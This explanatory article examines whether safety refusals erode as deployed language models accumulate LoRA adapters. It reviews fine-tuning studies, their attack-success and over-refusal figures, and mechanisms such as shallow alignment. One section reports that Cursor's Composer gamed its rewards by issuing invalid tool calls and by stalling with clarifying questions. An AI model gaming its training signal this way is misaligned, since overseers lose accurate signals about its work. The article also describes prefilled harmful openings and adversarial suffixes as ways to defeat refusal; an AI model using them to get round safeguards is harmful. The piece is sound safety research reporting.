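# Whether safety behaviour survives when deployed agents keep learning through stacked adapters

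## What does it mean for a released agent to keep learning through stacked adapters?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. In most products, training ends at release, and the weights stay fixed until the developer brings out another version. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, producing a new version means retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive.

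Many people who build agents would like them to keep learning after release. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent that works for one company for a year meets the same codebase and the same forms every day, and if its weights never change, it can keep making the same mistakes with them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to training a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, and then leaving it unchanged. They argue that the world keeps changing after release, so the best deployed agents never stop adapting.

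One way to let a released agent keep learning with little compute is to leave its original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each new skill. After some months, the agent may be running with a stack of adapters, but its safety training and the tests on which the developer based the decision to release it predate the first one. It is an open question how much of the tested behaviour remains as more adapters are added.

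### Safety training and refusal

Developers first pretrain a model to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and language but no settled policy about which requests to help with. They then train it to be an assistant, starting with example conversations. Next, the model writes its own answers, human raters or another model following written principles score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the conversations contain harmful requests, and refusals score highly on those.

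A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, such as one for working malware. Safety training also shapes behaviour that has little to do with refusing, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human oversight. Researchers focus mostly on refusal, partly because it is easy to count.

Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. They give the model a fixed list of requests, and a judge decides whether each answer complies. If the model complies with 12 requests out of 200, the rate is 6%, and a lower rate is safer. The requests may be plain or disguised, for example as part of a fictional story. The judge may be a person, a second language model with grading instructions, or a simple search for phrases like "I can't help with that". A phrase search counts even a rambling, useless answer as compliance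 if it contains no refusal phrase. Because the choice of judge affects the rate so much, results from different studies are rarely comparable. It is more informative to measure the change from the released model (the safety-trained model before anyone adds an adapter), using the same requests and the same judge.

Attack success rate alone can mislead in another way, since a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They often pick requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen process on Linux. If an adapter raises the attack success rate and lowers over-refusal, the model has probably become more compliant in general. If both rise, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a different fault and probably needs a different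 repair.

### Forgetting and interference

Further learning could weaken a model's refusals because it changes the same weights that produce them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says there is "no firewall" between safety weights and capability weights.

Neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all about filling in tax forms, the error doesn't measure whether the same change has made the model worse at French or at declining to write malware. Despite the name, the damage can be gradual.

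Interference is the damage that one weight update does to the effects of another update or of earlier training. It overlaps with forgetting, which happens when a model trains on something new, but it can also appear without further training, when an operator adds together two adapters that each work well alone.

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues trained large robot-control models on one task after another through adapters, with no special protection against forgetting. This plain method frequently beat sophisticated techniques designed to prevent forgetting. They credit the combination of a large pretrained model, small adapters, and reinforcement learning on the model's own current behaviour. The result is about robot skills, but it gives some reason to hope that agents can add skills without damaging older ones. Refusal could still fade while every task score stays steady,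 because none of the new tasks rewards it.

### What an adapter is

These adapters nearly always use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021). In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) called it the leading method for adapting a large model by training only a small number of parameters.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, may change every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with

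W + BA

where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. Only B and A change during training. Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A constant, usually fixed in advance, scales the correction up or down.

A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W because they are thin. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of around 7 billion parameters. It then holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter's rank is 16. Each of the two holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for the adapter's size as the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and outputs, compared with inputs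 times outputs for the full matrix.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two types of matrix, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes. This saving in storage is a large part of why stacks exist.

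Geometrically, a rank-16 adapter responds to only 16 combinations of the layer's 4,096 input numbers and can change the output in only 16 directions. Hu and colleagues found that even rank one or two sufficed for the tasks they tried on GPT-3. Part of the explanation is that the correction to a weight matrix computed from a single training example is itself of rank one, as Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, points out in a technical post.

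Ranks add up at most. Ten rank-16 adapters together change W by

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₁₀A₁₀

and this sum has rank 160 or less, with the lower figures arising where the adapters share directions. So even ten adapters leave most of the 4,096 directions alone. It would be a mistake to take much comfort from that. Rank limits how many directions a change can use and puts no limit on how far it goes along any of them, so a single adapter could do serious harm if refusal happened to depend on a direction it used. The limit also wears off as adapters accumulate. At 256 adapters of rank 16 the bound reaches 4,096 and no longer restricts anything. An operator who folded in a new adapter every hour would get there in eleven days.

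### Three kinds of stack

People use "stacking" for arrangements that behave quite differently, above all when something has gone wrong and the operator wants to go back.

In a sequential stack, the operator trains an adapter on the released model, adds its update BA to the weight matrix W, and stores the result as the new W. Each later adapter trains on top of the previous result. The latest adapter is easy to remove. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA gives back the earlier matrix. However, rounding in the low-precision number formats that operators use to save memory makes the recovery approximate, so a saved copy is safer. Removing the third adapter of ten is harder. The subtraction still works as arithmetic, but the seven later adapters learned their corrections with the third one in place, and without it they form a model that nobody has trained or tested. It is sounder to return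 to the copy saved before the third adapter and train the later seven again. An operator who saved neither copies nor adapters can only reinstall the released model and lose everything it has learned since release.

In a merged stack, each adapter is trained separately, starting from the same released model. The operator then combines the adapters by arithmetic on the weights, in the simplest case by adding or averaging the changes. An operator who kept the separate files can later remove any adapter by merging the rest again, without retraining. But because the adapters were not trained together, any interference between them first appears in the merged model.

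In a switched stack, the operator keeps the adapters in separate files and never folds them into W. Either a router, a small program that looks at each request, picks the adapter to use, or each customer has their own. To undo an adapter's changes, the operator deletes its file, which leaves W unchanged and doesn't affect anyone using a different adapter. This arrangement suits a business with many customers because, as Hu and colleagues noted, folding an adapter in makes it awkward to serve people with different adapters in the same batch of requests. By 2026 it had become ordinary engineering. *tLoRA* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes shared computing clusters that run many LoRA training jobs at once over a single frozen model, and aims to make those jobs run more efficiently together.

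In practice, routing between adapters and merging them can overlap. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats methods that mix several adapters, so that a model can handle tasks beyond those each adapter learned, as a separate category. A router that turns on three adapters for one request has in effect merged them temporarily, with the same chance of interference. Any rollback restores only the weights. If the faulty agent's output has already gone into its successors' training data, deleting the adapter does not remove that output.

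### Learning in weights and learning in text

Many agents remember things between sessions without changing their weights. According to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Other agents keep written skills, which are files of instructions for a type of task. In each case, the software adds the relevant text to the model's context when it is needed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that the model itself stays frozen, however elaborate such systems become.

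This is appealing for safety because a person can read a memory file, correct it or delete it, and deleting it leaves exactly the model that the developer tested. A note can still do damage, for example by telling the agent to skip a confirmation step, but a person can find it by reading the file. An adapter's 131,072 numbers per matrix mean nothing to a reader, so the operator has to run the model to learn what they do.

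In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of the start-up Engram, give two reasons to train a model's weights instead of relying only on notes. The first is that notes cost money, because the model must reread them every time. Biderman says that a model which has absorbed a team's knowledge can need a hundredth of the text, though this is his figure for his own product. Lin adds that a model doesn't get very far if it has to look up every basic fact before taking its next step in reasoning. Biderman compares notes to a person's sticky notes, which are useful but don't replace the intuition that person brings back to work the next morning. Neither founder wants to abolish notes, and agents will probably use both notes and trained weights.

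The distinction between bounded and unbounded updates matters at least as much. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the agent can move from the version that the developer tested. For example, a single adapter is bounded if it has a fixed rank and a cap on its size, and is retrained each time from the released model. A sequential stack with no limit on its length is unbounded, because the distance from the released model can keep growing even if each adapter is small and each new version is much like the one before. The distinction is a matter of degree, and an operator can choose how tightly to limit updates, since LoRA can be used either way.

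### Who updates weights after release

Several companies were doing this commercially in 2026, and not all of them with adapters.

Of the update schedules described publicly in detail, the fastest is for Composer, the coding model built into Cursor's code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that can release a new version as often as every five hours. The system collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust "all the model weights", runs a set of tests and releases the result if nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. By this description, Composer does not learn through adapters,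 so findings about adapter stacks apply to it only by analogy.

Composer also learned behaviours that the team did not want. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The team caught this through monitoring; otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. A loss of refusal would be much harder to notice this way, because people who want help with their code rarely make requests that a model should refuse. Jackson and colleagues name one of their test suites, CursorBench, but do not say whether any of the suites covers refusal.

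Trajectory, a start-up that retrains its customers' models on records of their use, uses LoRA adapters. Baseten, which serves these models, describes the release process in *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*. After a training run finishes, the adapter is merged into the base model, and the resulting version goes through technical checks. It is then released to part of the live traffic, where it is compared with the previous version. The whole process takes about an hour. Baseten writes that new versions arrive hourly, but MediaPost, a trade publication, reports that Trajectory retrains its models weekly and aims for hourly updates. Probably each release takes about an hour and most customers get one a week.

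Baseten does not say whether each new adapter trains on top of the previous one, which would make this a sequential stack, or starts afresh from the base model. It next plans to keep the adapters separate and select one per request, which would make a switched stack. Its listed checks test whether the merge is numerically correct and whether the model runs properly on the serving software. An intact model would pass them even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

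Engram trains a model for each team of users, and Lin says in the Sequoia Capital interview that it relies heavily on adapters, including LoRA. She and Biderman name Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners but don't say how often the models are updated. The method requires access to a model's weights, so it is easiest with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft says that the team behind Dragon Copilot, its assistant for doctors, continuously refines a fine-tuned model with customer feedback, but doesn't describe the method or schedule.

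In all of these, people design the training signal and build the tests that a new version must pass before it reaches users. Agents that direct their own training are still mostly confined to research. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes one such system, which still suffers from catastrophic forgetting, and quotes Zweiger, one of the system's developers, as saying that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off". The infrastructure for updating a running agent is further along. Research prototypes from 2026 already collect a working agent's interactions, train a LoRA adapter on them in the background and load it without a restart.

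Companies already update models many more times than researchers have tested. A model on Cursor's fastest schedule gets more than thirty updates in a week. Most researchers who have directly tested what happens to refusal used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and stopped after three to five adapters.

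## How much refusal is lost as adapters are added one after another?

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) both measured how much safety training a model loses as adapters are added with nothing to protect it. Both trained LoRA adapters on a sequence of harmless tasks and tested the model after each one. Both found large losses, but they disagree about how the loss builds up and whether the order of the tasks matters. The main safety score in *SafeAnchor* is also inconsistent.

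### Five adapters on Llama-2

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested a method that steers updates away from safety-relevant directions in the weights, and used a stack of adapters without this protection as the comparison. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023. They trained it on medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples of each, and later added finance and science. Every adapter had rank 16. They computed a safety score out of 100 after each adapter and repeated the sequence with five random seeds.

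| After training on | Safety score | Points lost | Share of remaining score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (released model) | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21% |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 24% |

The number of points lost with each adapter grows for the first three and then shrinks. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the slowdown to a floor, because they say even a badly damaged Llama-2 still refuses about 20% of harmful requests. But as a share of the remaining score, the loss hardly slows. The fourth and fifth adapters each removed about a quarter of what was left, more than the medicine or law adapter did. Three unprotected adapters lowered the score of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 88.7 to 39.2.

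Guo, Wu and Yiu describe the erosion as compounding. A single task order can't really establish that, because code always came third in this run and may simply be more damaging than medicine.

### Why the safety score doesn't add up

The score is an average of three numbers. The first is the refusal rate on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The second is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The third is 100 minus the score on BBQ, a test of social bias.

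An average of 91.4 across three parts requires a total of 274.2. If the released model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, those two parts would contribute 200, and TruthfulQA would have to supply the other 74.2. Published scores are lower. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) gives Llama-2-7B-Chat 45% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Meta's own paper, *Llama 2* (2023), uses a judge model to grade free-form answers, and even the much larger 34-billion-parameter chat model gets only 70.0% for truthfulness. With 45 on TruthfulQA, the composite could not exceed 81.7, and with 70 it could not exceed 90.

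The score of 24.9 at the other end of the sequence is also odd. It means the three parts add up to 74.7 points. If the refusal rate had fallen to its floor of about 20, the BBQ bias score would have to be at least 45, even if the model got every TruthfulQA question wrong. A BBQ score of zero means that a model's answers lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them, so a model that had only become worse at answering should move towards zero. It is hard to see why training on medicine and code would push the score so far away from zero.

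The Mistral figure is questionable for a similar reason. A composite of 88.7 requires a refusal rate of at least 66.1%, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 complied with 52.1% of HarmBench requests before any further training. Guo, Wu and Yiu don't say which version they used, and the two groups used different judges, so this comparison is weaker.

The most likely explanation is that 91.4 is a mislabelled refusal rate. In an appendix, Guo, Wu and Yiu set an alarm threshold for the refusal rate at 95% of 91.4, as if it were a refusal rate, and they attribute the late slowdown to a floor in refusals. If so, the attack success rate rose from 8.6% to 75.1% over five adapters, which is believable for this model. But this is a guess, and it would mean that the paper's formula is wrong. Another appendix gives the unprotected model the same average score on its domain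 tasks, 62.7, after medicine, after law and after code, which looks like one result copied across three columns.

So *SafeAnchor* can be used as evidence that unprotected adapters do serious damage, but the exact sizes it reports and the shape of its curve deserve little weight until someone publishes the three parts separately. Its one plain refusal figure is that, after three unprotected adapters, Llama-2 refused 31.2% of harmful requests with an adversarial suffix attached, which is a string of text optimised to defeat refusal. The paper gives no matching figure for the released model, so the loss is unknown.

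### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report plain attack success rates. They gave the model 240 HarmBench requests and used a classifier trained for HarmBench to label each answer as harmful or not. The three tasks were completing Python code, summarising German news articles and answering school science questions, again with 5,000 examples each. They ran all six possible task orders on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

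On average over the six orders, attack success rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3, from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral and from 2.1% to 8.5% on Gemma. In all eighteen sequences, it ended higher than in the released model. Attack success on Llama-3 also rose on other collections of harmful requests, for example from 3.0% to 25.3% on JailbreakBench. The full trajectories for the two main models are below.

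| Order of tasks | Llama-3 (released: 5.8%) | Mistral (released: 52.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 |
| Science, German, code | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 |
| German, code, science | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 |
| Code, science, German | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 |
| German, science, code | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 |
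| Science, code, German | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 |

Each task appears twice in each position, so averaging down the columns separates the effect of position from that of the task. On Llama-3, the first adapter added 17.3 points on average, the second 6.6 and the third 3.8. On Mistral, the changes were +12.2, +6.5 and −2.1. Most of the damage therefore came with the first adapter, whereas in *SafeAnchor* the losses grew until the third.

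These results are a poor basis for predicting a longer stack, because three steps are far too few to fit a curve to. If each new adapter removed a quarter of the remaining safety score, as the last two did in *SafeAnchor*, ten adapters would leave about 6 points out of 91, ignoring any floor. If the increases in attack success kept shrinking as they did on Llama-3, the rate would level off somewhere just under 40%, but those increases are averages, and one sequence jumped by more than 20 points at the third adapter.

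Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split the 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained three adapters on them in a row. Attack success rose by 22.9 points on Llama-3 and 17.5 on Mistral, so refusal can erode even when every adapter is trained on the same kind of task. In two of their six task orders, the first adapter learned the same 5,000 examples in one go, with the same number of weight updates. That single adapter added 24.6 points on Llama-3 and 7.1 on Mistral. Splitting the training into more adapters therefore made no visible difference on Llama-3 but more than doubled the rise in attack success on Mistral, though each figure comes from a single run.

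The number of adapters is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained single LoRA adapters on harmless general instructions, using different test requests. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after training on 100 examples, but was 44.8% after training on 5,000. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same 5,000 examples raised it only from 7.3% to 9.1%. One adapter trained on many examples can do more harm than a stack of adapters trained on few, and the amount of harm depends heavily on the model.

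### Does the order of tasks matter?

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2 on medicine, law and code in all six orders, and the unprotected model always ended between 40.5 and 44.9. They conclude that the erosion doesn't depend on order. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, final attack success across orders ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama-3, from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 5.8% to 15.4% on Gemma. Chance doesn't explain the spread on Llama-3, because repeating one order with three seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

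Differences in training don't explain the disagreement either, because the two groups trained their adapters in nearly the same way. Both used rank 16, the same scaling and the same peak learning rate, adapted the same four matrices in each layer, and made three passes through 5,000 examples per task.

The metric could explain much of this difference. If order affects only refusal, and refusal is a third of the composite, a spread of 32.5 points on Llama-3 would shrink to about 11 on the composite scale, Mistral's 18.3 to about 6, and Gemma's 9.6 to about 3. The 4.4-point spread in *SafeAnchor* falls within that range. However, this explanation fails if the composite is really a mislabelled refusal rate, because there would be no other components to dilute the effect.

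The tasks differ as well. Medicine, law and code are all in English, and the medical and legal tasks mostly call for short answers. Python code, German summaries and science answers have less in common. Order would make no difference if the three tasks were identical, so it makes sense that it would matter less when they are similar. Nobody seems to have run both sets of tasks on the same model. The choice of model clearly matters too, since the spread on Llama-3 was more than three times the spread on Gemma with the same tasks. Llama-2 may simply be less sensitive to order. Guo, Wu and Yiu's Mistral run would have been the natural comparison, but they tried different orders only on Llama-2.

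The two studies weakly agree on which kind of task is worst to finish with. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, sequences that ended with science questions did worst on both main models. On Llama-3 they averaged 47.7%, compared with 22.1% for sequences that ended with code. In *SafeAnchor*, the two lowest final scores, 40.5 and 41.3, came from the orders that ended with medicine, which also consists of exam questions. The gap in *SafeAnchor* is only two or three points, about the same as the variation between seeds, so it is a hint at best.

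The order in which adapters are added probably matters, at least when the tasks are very different. The second study reports a plain attack success rate for every step, and its main result holds on three models.

The step-by-step figures also show that an adapter's effect on safety depends on its place in the sequence. On Llama-3, training on science questions raised the attack success rate by less than 5 points when it came first, but by 13 points in one sequence and 22 in the other when it came last. Training on code raised the rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first and lowered it when it came last, in one case from 38.8% to 24.6%. An operator who tests a new adapter on the released model therefore learns little about what it will do on top of nine others.

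A fall in harmful answers, like the one after training on code, doesn't necessarily mean that refusals came back. The classifier counts only harmful answers, so if a model responded to a harmful request with a useless line of Python, that response would count as safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published the individual answers, so someone could check whether this happened.

### Refusals of harmless requests fall too

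The stacks also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The released Llama-3 refused 72.4% of them, but after three unprotected adapters it refused 12.3%, averaged over the six orders. Mistral went from 13.0% to 4.0%. Gemma, tested in one order, went from 79.0% to 60.6%.

The changes were small on XSTest, an easier collection of the same type. Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 4.8% to 4.1%, while Gemma's rose from 16.0% to 18.0%.

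After a few updates, most of the pointless refusals that users often met in the released Llama-3 would be gone, but the model would also be more willing to help with harmful requests. Users would complain less, so an operator could easily take the change for good news.

A general shift towards compliance would produce this pattern, but so could a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice something from their willingness to report it, offers a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Applied to refusals, it is

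d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If a model becomes more compliant across the board, both rates fall and d′ can stay where it was. If it treats all requests alike, d′ is zero.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one classifier, WildGuard, to count refusals on 60 toxic requests from OR-Bench and on 500 requests from OR-Bench-hard. Their averages over three of the six orders give these values:

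| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, released | 97% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3, three adapters | 64% | 11.1% | 1.6 |
| Mistral, released | 72% | 13.0% | 1.7 |
| Mistral, three adapters | 15% | 3.9% | 0.7 |

Llama-3 seems to have become less ready to refuse requests in general, while still telling toxic requests from harmless ones about as well as before. The small rise in d′, which measures that ability, is well within the error expected from 60 requests. Mistral became much less ready to refuse and much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Its refusal rate for toxic requests fell to 15%, not far above its rate for harmless ones.

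Even Mistral may still have represented internally which requests were harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and points out that refusal rates can't show which of the two has degraded. Researchers have to examine the model's internal representations to find out.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, until three models complied with most harmful requests. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. The models still encoded which requests were harmful, even though they no longer refused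 most of them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found much the same after harmless training. In their damaged Llama-3.1, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster and overtook it. However, they trained all the weights in that experiment, and neither group tested stacked adapters. The best guess is that unprotected adapters mainly damage the step from recognising harm to refusing. That should be easier to repair than a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

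### Longer sequences and newer models

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the longest training sequence of any study with a safety test. It is also the oldest of these studies, and its result differs from the later ones. Wang and colleagues trained models on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each. GPT-4 then compared the answers of the trained Llama-2 chat models with those of the originals on 178 prompts that asked for hateful text. It rated most pairs as ties, and Wang and colleagues concluded that safety was "largely unaffected".

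The choice of tasks can't explain why this result differs from the later findings, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took all three of their tasks from *TRACE*. The test is the more likely reason. Although most pairs tied, the new answer could still have been worse in a sizeable minority, and hateful text is only one kind of harm. The models had also deteriorated badly in other ways. With LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 12.7 on the eight tasks it had just been trained on, compared with 48.7 when the researchers trained all its weights. A model in that state may produce no hateful text simply because it can't write much at all. The size of the loss depends on how researchers measure it, and this result doesn't show that eight adapters are safe.

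Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained rank-32 adapters on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Without protection, attack success on the AdvBench collection averaged 36.7% over the four stages on Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% on Qwen3-4B. The first two models had started at 2.1% and 3.2%. These averages don't show the final rate or how the rate changed from stage to stage. The rates also varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points on Llama-3.1. On HarmBench, the same Llama-3.1 stack averaged 27.8%.

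None of these models is large or recent by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 13 billion parameters and appears only in *TRACE*. Larger models may or may not lose less refusal. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite earlier research by Ji and colleagues in which larger models reverted more strongly towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, but that research did not involve stacked adapters.

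## Why does training on harmless tasks weaken refusal?

The models in these experiments learned to write Python, summarise German news and answer exam questions. None of these tasks rewards compliance with harmful requests, yet the models refused such requests less often afterwards. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which can be true together because they explain different parts of the process.

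### Small losses that add up

At each training step, the software calculates the gradient, the direction in which the error on the current examples rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose g_task is the gradient for a new task and g_safe is the gradient for a set of safety examples. A step of size η on the new task changes the error on the safety examples by roughly

−η (g_safe · g_task)

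If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive, and learning the task improves safety a little. If they point in broadly opposite directions, which is called gradient conflict, the safety error rises. Ordinary task data contains no refusals, so later training does not reliably repair the damage.

Small conflicts matter because their effects can add up. Suppose a model has a refusal score of 1.0 for a harmful request and stops refusing when the score drops below 0.5. Each harmless update lowers the score by 0.1. After five updates the score is 0.5 and the model still refuses. After the sixth it is 0.4 and the model complies. An operator who tests after every update sees five passes and then a failure, although the sixth update did no more damage than the first.

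Across a long list of requests, the attack success rate climbs gradually if the starting scores are widely spread, because the model stops refusing a few requests at a time. If nearly all the scores start close to 1.0, the rate stays flat and then jumps.

The toy case assumes that every update pushes the same way, which needs explaining. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, so their dot product should be close to zero and as often positive as negative. If each update moved the score up or down by 0.1 at random, 25 updates would typically shift it by about 0.5, and refusal would get stronger half the time. But every sequence in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments raised attack success, so something makes harmless training push fairly consistently against refusal.

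Bach and colleagues looked for the training examples responsible for weakening refusal. They took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, calculated the size of the gradient each one produced in the released model, and trained on different subsets of 3,000. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random subset, and to only 5.8% with examples that had medium-sized gradients. The subsets ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B.

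The large-gradient examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where the released model would write a paragraph but the training answer was only a word or two. Capping the size of each training step was not enough to prevent the damage, so the choice of examples matters too. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports a related result with LoRA adapters. In its legal data, citation strings made up 81% of the weight in the training error and the answers 5%. Changing how training divides that weight changed how much safety the model lost, even at the same task accuracy. The model can therefore learn the task without losing some of that safety.

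Bach and colleagues also found a counterpart to the toy model's threshold. They shifted the weights by increasing amounts in 100 random directions and measured attack success at each step. Earlier work had found that attack success stays low within a "safety basin" around the released model and rises abruptly at the edge. Training on even the middling examples shrank this basin. On Llama-3.1, it raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.9%, but lowered the average safety margin across the basin from 67.7 to 59.3. An adapter can apparently reduce the margin left for the next one without changing behaviour much.

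Gradient conflict is a claim about the direction of updates, and there is much less evidence about their direction than about their size. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction leading back to the pretrained model, not with gradients from safety examples. They found weak to moderate correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in the final layer and none in the middle layers. The toy case is also too simple because it assumes that each update weakens refusal by a fixed amount. Real gradients depend on the current weights, so the same task can conflict with refusal at one point in a sequence and not at another, as training on code did on Llama-3.

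### Refusal in the first few words

Training on harmless tasks might consistently weaken refusal because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining alone teaches a model that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. When the researchers started the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens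 of a harmful reply, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training encourages models to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it.

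Training on harmless tasks may weaken refusal by changing how the model starts its responses. A chat model puts very high probability on openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task data usually starts directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. After only ten training steps, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 13.6% with a database-query task and to 22.1% with dialogue summaries. Those ten steps accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total increase, as the rates after more than 600 steps were 14.9% and 25.5%.

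If the opening tokens are the problem, protecting them should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective so that the first five tokens could not move far from the released model's predictions. They combined this with warm-up, which means starting with very small steps and increasing them over the first ten. Their additional experiments separate the two measures:

| Training method | Attack success after dialogue summaries | Attack success after database queries |
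|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Standard with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Opening tokens protected, no warm-up | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Opening tokens protected, with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% |

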